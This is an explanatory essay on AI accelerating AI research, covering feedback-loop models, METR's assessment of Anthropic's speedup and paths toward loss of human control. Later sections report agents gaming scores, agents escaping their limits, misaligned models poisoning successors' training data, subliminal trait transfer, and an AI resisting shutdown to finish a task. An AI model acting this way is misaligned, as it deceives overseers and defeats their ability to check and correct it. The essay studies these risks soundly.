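When AI can improve only one of two necessary parts of training, progress can come in a growth spurt that accelerates and then fades. In the example that Cunningham and colleagues give, the costs of the two parts add up:

total cost = cost of the part AI can improve + cost of the other part

Suppose the costs are 80 and 20, and the loop would have a strength of 1.5 if AI could improve everything. If AI can improve only one part, the loop's strength is 1.5 multiplied by that part's share of the total cost.

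| Doublings of efficiency in the improvable part | Total cost | Overall efficiency | Improvable share of cost | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 + 20 = 100 | 1× | 80% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 40 + 20 = 60 | 1.7× | 67% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20 + 20 = 40 | 2.5× | 50% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 10 + 20 = 30 | 3.3× | 33% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 5 + 20 = 25 | 4× | 20% | 0.3 |
| No limit | 0 + 20 = 20 | 5× | 0% | 0 |

Progress on the improvable part accelerates at first, but after one doubling the feedback loop has weakened to the threshold for further acceleration. Growth in overall efficiency slows even sooner, because each doubling of the improvable part also adds less to the total. Someone who saw only the early acceleration could mistake it for the start of an intelligence explosion.

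Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double that. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture.

A stalled spurt of progress can start again if AI learns to improve the part that held it back. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks as AI improves. If that share fell from 20 per cent to 10 and then to 5, the maximum speedup of research would rise from five times to ten and then twenty. How fast the share shrinks may matter more than its size today. The model covers only AI's ability to replace human thinking and leaves out the computing power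 needed for experiments.

### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, the abilities that the loop depends on, from broad capability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Suppose each doubling of efficiency makes AI 20 per cent better at AI research, but improves its work in hospitals and law firms by 20 per cent the first time and by half as much with each further doubling. After ten doublings, it would be about six times as good at AI research and less than one and a half times as good at the other work.

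They think this kind of lopsided acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably extend to mathematics and much of programming, where checking is also easy. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. That is compatible with rapid progress inside AI companies, though it could also mean firms are slow to adopt what already works.

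The gap might not last, because an AI that was good only at AI research could discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples. Those models could then learn the jobs for which data is scarce.

### Buying more computers

Over a few months, a company has to work with roughly the chips it already has. It can move some from serving customers to research, but moving all of the $1.8 billion that OpenAI spent on running its models in 2024 would have increased its research and training budget by only 36 per cent. Large training runs also take time, and Epoch AI estimates that the final run for GPT-4.5 took between 90 and 165 days. Computing power for experiments and the length of training runs are therefore the main physical limits over months. Poor judgement also limits current agents. A better model could remove that limit as soon as it came out, or the limit might remain for several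 generations of models.

Over years, revenue can buy more hardware. The fuller model by Cunningham and colleagues combines the loop through algorithms with loops through money, and their total strength must exceed 1 for the process to sustain itself. If the algorithm loop has a strength of 0.5, and spending on larger training runs and on more research computing adds 0.3 each, the total is 1.1, though no single loop could sustain itself. The loops through money depend on broad capability, since customers pay for useful work and not for better AI research. Investors can pay in advance and currently finance much of the spending.

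OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. But research has to compete with customers for chips, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for running models appears to be growing much faster than supply.

Data centres take a long time to build, and people can stop their construction. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Some data also depends on slow events, such as whether a medical treatment works after five years, and an AI that thinks quickly can't get it any sooner. Eventually money becomes a limit too. If OpenAI's computing budget kept tripling every year, it would pass $36 trillion in 2032, more than the United States economy now produces in a year.

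## How much AI already speeds up AI research

If shortages of computing power, data or judgement were holding AI research back, the effect should be visible in its pace. Companies keep most of the records needed to measure that pace secret, but from 12 August to 29 October 2026 Anthropic let METR staff examine its internal data and hold about 15 interviews with key employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

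METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. It wrote a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### From test scores to a doubled pace

The main public evidence is METR's comparison of how fast Anthropic's models' scores rose before and after October 2025 on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's interpretation that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

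METR's overall judgement has a wider range. The team wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3 or 3, and its members disagreed among themselves.

The arbitrary zero point of such an index does not affect the rate, which depends only on differences between scores. The spacing of the points does affect it, because if a point near the top of the scale takes less real improvement than one lower down, the rate will seem to rise even when the real pace of improvement is constant.

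METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This doesn't mean that compute contributed nothing. If compute kept growing at its old pace, it would have kept pushing the index up at the old pace, and everything else would have had to speed up by more than the total did. Suppose half of the earlier progress came from adding compute. The other half would then have had to go 2.8 times as fast to bring the total to 1.9:

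0.5 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.9

METR had thought a clear acceleration in AI progress would be surprising, partly because ideas get harder to find and much of the progress depends on compute. Other inputs would therefore have to grow very substantially to double the overall pace.

It is harder to establish how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's highly uncertain estimate of about 80 per cent. In its full analysis, METR estimated how much of the speedup came from compute, data and better algorithms, and its interviews and surveys were consistent with AI use having doubled the pace. But Anthropic has never run the same research programme without AI, so the 80 per cent is a judgement. In the example above, AI would account for about seven of the nine extra points a year. Without the increased use of AI, the index would be rising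 by about 12 points a year instead of 19, so AI has raised the pace by about 60 per cent.

METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

It also looked for shortages of new algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments that might stop further progress in the next 12 months, and found no evidence of a significant bottleneck. It isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. The finding is still evidence against the idea that a shortage of compute for experiments already cancels out what AI adds. It is weaker evidence about a much faster loop, because a supply of compute that is enough at twice the old pace might not be enough at ten times.

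### Where the estimate could be wrong

Like most benchmarks, the AECI consists of tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may rise faster than a model's ability to do work that nobody can score. This may be more true of the AECI, which is Anthropic's version, than of Epoch AI's index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd says he couldn't get a clear explanation of how the two differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic (many-step) tasks, while mathematics drives more of the progress at the top of Epoch AI's. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because he thinks agentic coding matters more for starting a feedback loop. The same emphasis would make it a worse measure of general capability.

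The baseline may be too low. METR lists reasons why Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, and any slow stretch before October 2025 makes the following year look faster. A change of method might also explain part of the speedup. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and the best fit was one trend for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. Suppose the index rose by 8 points a year in the first half of METR's baseline period and by 12 in the second half, after reasoning models arrived. A present rate of 19 would be 1.9 times the average for the whole period but only 1.6 times the rate in the second half. Humans invented reasoning models, and their success does not require a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

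The estimate also depends on which models are included. The system card (a company's technical report on a new model) for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR got 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that these models, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. A few recent models at the end of a trend line can change its slope considerably, which is one reason the interval is so wide.

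The figure of 1.9 could also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further and that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

Readers can't evaluate most of this themselves, and METR admits that the redactions make the public rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it stood to gain from appearing to advance quickly.

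There are better reasons to trust METR. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. It also seems to have found more acceleration than it expected. According to the newsletter thezvi, METR's team did not expect a substantial speedup, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Unlike thezvi, I think their surprise is some evidence.

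Anthropic's staff mostly use AI as an assistant. As METR understands it, AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic researchers described "signs of life".

### Eight times the code

Anthropic's own figures are larger. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged into its software in May 2026. The company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024.

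Producing eight times as much code can speed up research by much less than eight times, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a project takes a researcher 20 hours of coding and 20 hours of choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project takes 2.5 + 20 = 22.5 hours instead of 40. The researcher can then finish about 1.8 times as many projects in the same time, and even instant coding would only double the number.

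In this example the amount of code also rises only 1.8-fold, because each project needs as much code as before. A reader commenting on Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's figure argued that if half the work isn't coding and can't go any faster, the amount of code should at most double. Anthropic saw eight times as much, so its staff must be writing more code for each result. Some of the extra code is probably for tests, charts and variations on an experiment that nobody would have bothered with when code took more work to write.

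Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the figure still implies a large gain. People choose how to spend their time, so they presumably find the extra code worth having. A standard economic formula illustrates the reasoning:

output = code^s × other work^(1−s)

Here s is the importance of coding, which in this formula equals the share of time people spend on it. If the other work stays the same, writing eight times as much code doubles output when s is one third and multiplies it by 2.8 when s is one half. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of individual researchers at Anthropic.

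He assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025. If half of the new lines were padding, the real increase would be fourfold, and the gain would fall to 1.6 times if s is one third and 2 times if s is one half. Others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions and conclusion.

### What staff report about themselves

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR regarded the answers as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

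People are also poor judges of their own speed. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") describes a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19 per cent longer with it, yet afterwards they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but their misjudgement of their own speed is harder to dismiss.

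METR ran a second study with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first, but reported in February that the results were hard to interpret (METR 2026). Some programmers and tasks dropped out of the sample, and AI may have helped those most. Programmers who expect AI to save them a day's work on a task have little reason to enter it in a trial where they might not be allowed to use AI.

| What was compared | Result |
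|---|---|
| Experienced programmers with and without AI, 2025 trial | 19% slower |
| Value of work, survey of 349 technical workers, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times (median) |
| Anthropic's merged code per day, 2021–2024 and spring 2026 | 8 times |
| Anthropic staff's own productivity, October 2026 polls | 12 times |
| Growth of Anthropic's index before and after October 2025 | 1.9 times |

The survey of technical workers appears in METR's *Featured Research*. METR says there are reasons to doubt that the gains are as large as people report. Only the last row concerns the pace of AI progress. The other rows concern inputs to it, and a large gain in one input can lead to only a modest gain in the pace of progress.

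### How much of the work AI leads

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate.

If those tasks had once taken up 26 per cent of staff time and now took none, the work would go at most 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74 per cent would still take as long as before. This measure leaves out AI's help with tasks that people still lead, which METR found to be the main source of acceleration. According to thezvi, Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But the last tasks to be automated are likely to be the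 hardest. One example is recognising that an idea has failed and starting again, which agents did badly when Kirgis and colleagues tested them.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

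Public records of discoveries could provide a check that doesn't depend on a company's data or its employees' impressions. METR's *Notes* describe an August 2026 study in which Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined whether language models had raised the rate of discovery in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Such records measure results instead of effort, but changes inside a company show up in them late because they don't include unreleased models and secret methods. The rate could also rise because more people are searching, or stay flat despite progress if the remaining discoveries are harder.

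### Anthropic's threshold

For most of 2026, Anthropic said that its research had not doubled in speed. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) breaks into two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. Second, the speedup must plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

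METR had already criticized how Anthropic assessed this kind of risk. In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR agreed in a review published in May, but mainly because other evidence, including its own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research in key fields. It found that Anthropic's staff survey had too few participants and answer options that were too coarse, and that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument considered only full automation and overlooked the possibility of research speeding up substantially before then, which is the kind of acceleration METR measured in the autumn.

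In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster, but did not believe research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its models did so well on its task-based tests that the tests could no longer measure improvements. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi.

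That finding can be reconciled with METR's. An acceleration of at least 1.5 times is consistent with 1.9, and METR's interval runs from well below a doubling to well above it. METR also had later data, including models that finished training in September and October. The baselines differed too, since METR compared the past year with the average rate before October 2025, whereas Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If the fastest earlier rate was higher than the average, an acceleration of 1.9 times on METR's measure would be smaller on Anthropic's.

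METR and Anthropic disagreed more about the summer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, and that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration at the time.

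Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic agreed four days later, but for a different reason. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November filing in which Anthropic says it has met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says that the new model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements can both be true because the system card covers a single model, while the filing covers the company's expected progress. McCandlish had promised a fuller analysis from Anthropic within weeks of METR's assessment.

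### A loop or a higher level of help

A doubled pace could be a one-time increase. If AI stays as useful as it is now, an index that used to rise by 10 points a year will rise by 19 points this year and each year after. If each year's gain instead speeds up research as much as the last one did, the index will rise by 19 points this year, 36 the next and 69 the year after. The two paths are identical so far, so METR's comparison of one period before October 2025 with one period after it can't distinguish between them. However, METR also found signs that some growth rates have recently risen further, which fits the second path better.

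METR also measured a company that was still expanding, so the acceleration may not be self-sustaining. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup, but it did not rule out ordinary growth as a source of the progress. If Anthropic stopped adding computers and staff, its models might improve more slowly than they did in 2024, even with today's AI help. The 15 per cent threshold for a self-sustaining loop concerns how much one more index point adds to research effort when everything else stays the same, and a comparison of growth rates does not show that.

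The strength of the computing bottleneck remains uncertain, because very different combinations of productivity and scarcity could produce a similar pace of progress. Davidson's formula for research speed shows this if we treat research speed as the pace of progress. When σ is 0.5, meaning that computers and researchers replace each other poorly, a twelvefold increase in thinking makes research 1.85 times as fast. When σ is 1, a fourfold increase makes it twice as fast. Both results are close to what METR measured, but raising the amount of thinking to 100 times its original level would make research 1.98 times as fast in the first case and ten times as fast in the second.

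METR's failure to find a bottleneck favours the second case, and the self-reported twelvefold gains would favour the first if taken literally, but neither is strong evidence.

Cotra's article warns that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds". The measurements show fairly well that AI progress at one company has sped up, and they make it likely that AI is the main reason, but they don't yet show that the acceleration compounds. We would expect similar measurements early in a self-sustaining loop, but also from a company that has very good tools and keeps buying more computers.

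## From rapid improvement to loss of human control

Even if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, it doesn't follow that people will lose control of AI. A chess program can go from beginner to champion in a day and still stop when someone closes the window. To get from rapid improvement to lost control, the argument needs further premises:

1. Developers let AI systems act in the world and help design their successors.
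2. At least one of these systems has aims that conflict with what people want.
3. People fail to notice or correct this before the system can prevent them from doing so.
4. Therefore people lose control.

Line 1 already largely describes AI companies. Neuron counts and growth models don't support line 2. Speed matters mainly for line 3, because faster improvement leaves less time to find and correct mistakes. Researchers call a system misaligned if it pursues aims its developers didn't intend, and they call the work of preventing this alignment research.

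### Less time to test

Suppose a company takes six months to build a model and one month to test it. Skipping the tests would shorten the cycle by a seventh. If AI cuts the building time to one month and testing still takes a month, skipping the tests would halve the cycle. A company therefore gains more by skipping tests as the rest of the work gets faster.

This leads to trouble only if testing speeds up less than building and companies don't wait for it to catch up. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can read it. That bottleneck is safe in itself because it slows the loop down. The danger comes from removing it before an equally good check can replace it. Anthropic now uses an automated reviewer to check proposed changes to its code. It estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents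 on its Claude website, which is useful but would still have let the other two-thirds through.

People outside the companies also need time to prepare defences. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. Defenders have a better chance of keeping up in cybersecurity, where attack and defence are both mostly digital.

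### Successors designed by AI

Developers can't reliably read a model's aims from its parameters, so they mostly judge them by its behaviour. But a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. If an AI with unknown aims designs the next model, those aims could influence that model. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors. It might, for instance, slip examples that favour its own aims into the training data.

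To do this, the system would need aims that last beyond a single task, the skill to build them into another model, and a way past human and automated checks. The second requirement is hard to meet because developers don't know how to set a model's aims reliably, and an AI might not either. This difficulty could give the AI a reason not to build a successor, as Chalmers suggested, but it could also lead to a successor whose aims match neither the developers' nor the AI's.

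In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted outside the limits people had set for them. This shows that containment can fail, but not that the agents had lasting aims of their own.

### Traits that pass from model to model

A fault could also spread without any system intending it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), who studied it further in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

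1. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A program discards any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. The researchers train a second model, the student, on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

After training only on numbers, the student sometimes names cats far more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and reported that harmful behaviour could spread in the same way. The effect disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models (the networks that pretraining produces). This suggests that the numbers carry traces of the teacher's parameters, which affect only a student that started from nearly the same parameters.

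Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on further conditions. They worked mainly with open-weight models and LoRA, a training method that saves computation by leaving a model's parameters unchanged and training a small number of additional ones. In one experiment, a model's preference for wolves rose from 9 to 50 per cent of answers when the researchers tested it with the same background instructions as in training, but to only 13 per cent without them. The effect also disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters instead of using LoRA.

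Their title claims a little too much, because some of the strongest results come from models made by OpenAI, which doesn't disclose how its training service works. A trait that depends on the base model, the training method and the wording of the instructions is unlikely to survive a long series of newly trained networks. It could more easily pass between releases that share a base model. The experiments also show that removing every visible sign of a trait from training data doesn't always prevent a model trained on that data from acquiring it.

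Faults can also spread in more ordinary ways. If one model writes the training examples for the next, or grades its answers, the next may learn the same mistakes from visible errors in those examples or grades. A fault persists only if it survives the checks at every step. If it has a 50 per cent chance of surviving each handover, it has only about a 3 per cent chance of surviving five. If nobody tests for it, its chance of surviving all five may be close to 100 per cent.

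### One developer pulls ahead

Rapid improvement could also turn a small lead into a very large one. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. If progress became ten times as fast and the delay stayed the same, open models would be behind by what would take 40 months at the old pace.

They calculate that progress could speed up that much within about a year and a half of full automation. They use the growth model with λ at 1.4 and β at 1.01, and leave out shortages of computing power and data. The estimates come from three fields of AI research, and in two of them the plausible range includes values at which the loop fades.

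The AI workforce could be very large by then. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and that an AI agent uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They widen this estimate to a range of 2 million to 200 million, and assume that an AI with expert-level ability would cost no more to run than today's models.

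A lead in AI research becomes power over others only if rivals can't copy the methods and the leader can turn better models into something like military or political strength. Chan and colleagues think a state might do this in cyberspace. They add that rivals who feared such an outcome could threaten to attack first. But if Hanson is right that progress depends on a large community, a lead would probably be hard to keep. This route also differs from the others because most of humanity would lose control to a company or government that used obedient AI, not to the AI itself.

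### Automated safety research

Systems that speed up AI research might also speed up safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published in August. They asked teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to correct known faults in a small open-weight model, one fault at a time. The ten faults included deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and answering disguised harmful requests.

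Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests, and the agents used the scores to decide what to try next, for up to 48 hours. If c is the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closes on each of n tests,

score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

A method that closes 64 per cent of the gap on one test and 25 per cent on another scores 40 per cent, while one that closes 90 per cent on the first and none on the second scores zero. The agents therefore couldn't succeed by closing the gap on only the easiest test.

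The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults, including on a test they had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the faults, and gave them up to eight hours per idea. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. But the agents could learn from their scores, and their result was the best of about 150 attempts, while the researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed.

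Another experiment came closer to recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The corrected model scored 65 per cent on alignment, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, although the early version had already received some alignment training and the score covers only the ten faults.

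Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating, with 39 cases among 1,601 methods. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. The team reported none of these methods as results. They note that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, so we can infer little from the low rate about a system that tries hard to hide its cheating.

All of this concerns faults that people already know how to test for. Chen and colleagues warn that some faults may appear only when a model works for days, which would make each trial slow. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, in April, agents did far better than two human researchers at getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one, but the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

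Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, think the harder problem is judging the evidence. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to assess whether the next is safe. They argue that this could go wrong even if no system deliberately sabotages the work, because training with human feedback rewards research that looks correct to people, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that reviewers miss.

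A company can also make mistakes when it combines test results. Suppose it runs five tests, each of which would miss a dangerous model one time in five. All five will miss it about one time in 3,000 if they fail independently, but one time in five if they share the same blind spot. AI researchers that share parameters and training data make a shared blind spot more likely, and a company that assumed the tests were independent would be far too confident.

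In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this, because a company might deploy a misaligned system before anyone discovers the mistake. They describe how automated safety research could fail, but don't estimate how likely that is. Their argument applies most strongly to judgements about systems much more capable than today's, whereas Chen and colleagues report success in work with clear scores.

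### Reasons to expect people to stay in control

One reply to these worries is that progress will be gradual enough to correct mistakes. A scientist at a leading AI company took this view in one of the 25 interviews described in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). The scientist objected to the idea that somebody will suddenly get self-improvement working one day, and said that "it seems much more gradual".

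Small steps make a sudden loss of control less likely, but they help only if people outside the company can see them and someone is willing to act. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether the summer's models had already crossed a threshold, even with access to the company's records. People could also hand over the work so gradually that eventually nobody knows how to do it without AI. Chan and colleagues list this loss of expertise as one way oversight could weaken.

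Another reply is that many competing systems will check one another. A company could use a rival's model to look for faults in its own, and no single system could overpower the rest. Chan and colleagues accept that the spread of capabilities could help preserve such checks. This only works if the systems have similar abilities but different faults. Models with similar training may miss the same faults, and competition gives their owners a reason to spend less time on testing. Competition therefore protects better against one dominant developer than against a fault that all the systems share.

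The objection that greater capability doesn't imply hostile aims is correct, and Good's argument gives no reason to expect a more intelligent machine to hate people. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal, so greater intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims either. A system could also resist control without being hostile. If it is determined to finish a task, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because that would prevent it from finishing.

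That reasoning assumes a system that puts its goal above almost everything else. A model that had learned to treat a human instruction to stop as part of its task would not have that reason to resist. Whether people lose control therefore depends on what developers manage to teach a system and how well they can check what it has learned, not on intelligence alone.

### What researchers say

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and published the results in March 2026. Twenty of the researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, researchers said this automation would make other dangers worse, and in 17 they worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Six mentioned the concentration of power. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively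 improve itself, though 16 interviews included doubts about explosive growth.

Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections fail. Academics suspected that companies exaggerate because they need investors. Both explanations may be true, since the people who see rapid progress up close also tend to work for companies that profit from it.

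The 20 out of 25 shouldn't be read as 80 per cent of AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and similar terms, and others through personal contacts. People who take the subject seriously were probably more likely to accept. The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured.

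Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to use models that could greatly speed up AI research only internally, while only a fifth expected a public release. If companies do keep such models internal, outsiders might not learn about a dangerous advance until well after it happened.

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues made addressing this lack of visibility the first of three priorities for governments. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The group wants governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their models improve, and what goes wrong. They say existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to report.

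The second priority is to find ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion. Governments could limit how fast capabilities rise, prepare to pause particular research in data centres, and develop ways to verify international agreements. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a government might abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except one it favours.

The third is to prepare for the consequences through emergency plans, better defences against biological attacks, and legal limits on how governments use AI. These preparations would have to come before an explosion, because passing laws and building vaccine factories take years. The paper says that an explosion "could" happen, and its authors consider one far from certain (Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). Its author list is good evidence that leading researchers, including some at the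 companies concerned, take the risk seriously, but it doesn't make the growth estimates any more precise.

### Thresholds and calls to slow down

AI companies had already included self-improvement in their safety rules. OpenAI's April 2025 framework set its highest level of concern at a superhuman AI researcher or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace, a much higher threshold than Anthropic's doubled pace. Anthropic's policy requires additional safeguards as its models reach such thresholds, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

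The researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues disagreed about fixed limits of this kind. One called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another pointed out that the more precisely a company defines a threshold, the less it matches the danger people care about. Anthropic's experience supports both views. The company had to take a public position because of its threshold, but its answer depended on which earlier period it chose for comparison. Several interviewees preferred mandatory reporting, which doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what pace of improvement is too fast.

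In December 2025, OpenAI said self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). In June 2026, Anthropic went further and asked for an option to "slow or temporarily pause" the development of the most capable AI, Scientific American reported. It also proposed a global agreement with a way to verify that competitors were complying, according to To Vima.

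Critics accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. Outlook Business' *anthropic says ai can build itself asks rivals to slow down* quotes David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, who complained that Anthropic warned of catastrophe and then raced ahead. Gary Marcus said the company wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take".

In September, Anthropic's chief executive made a more definite proposal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower gains in capability so that safety work could keep up, but not for a halt. His reasons were that AI had begun to help build its successors and that agents had recently escaped their limits. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out the plan:

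1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, so that they can check its training and safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. He also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supported restrictions on selling China advanced chips. These positions make the third step harder, because China would have to cooperate with countries that were trying to keep it behind.

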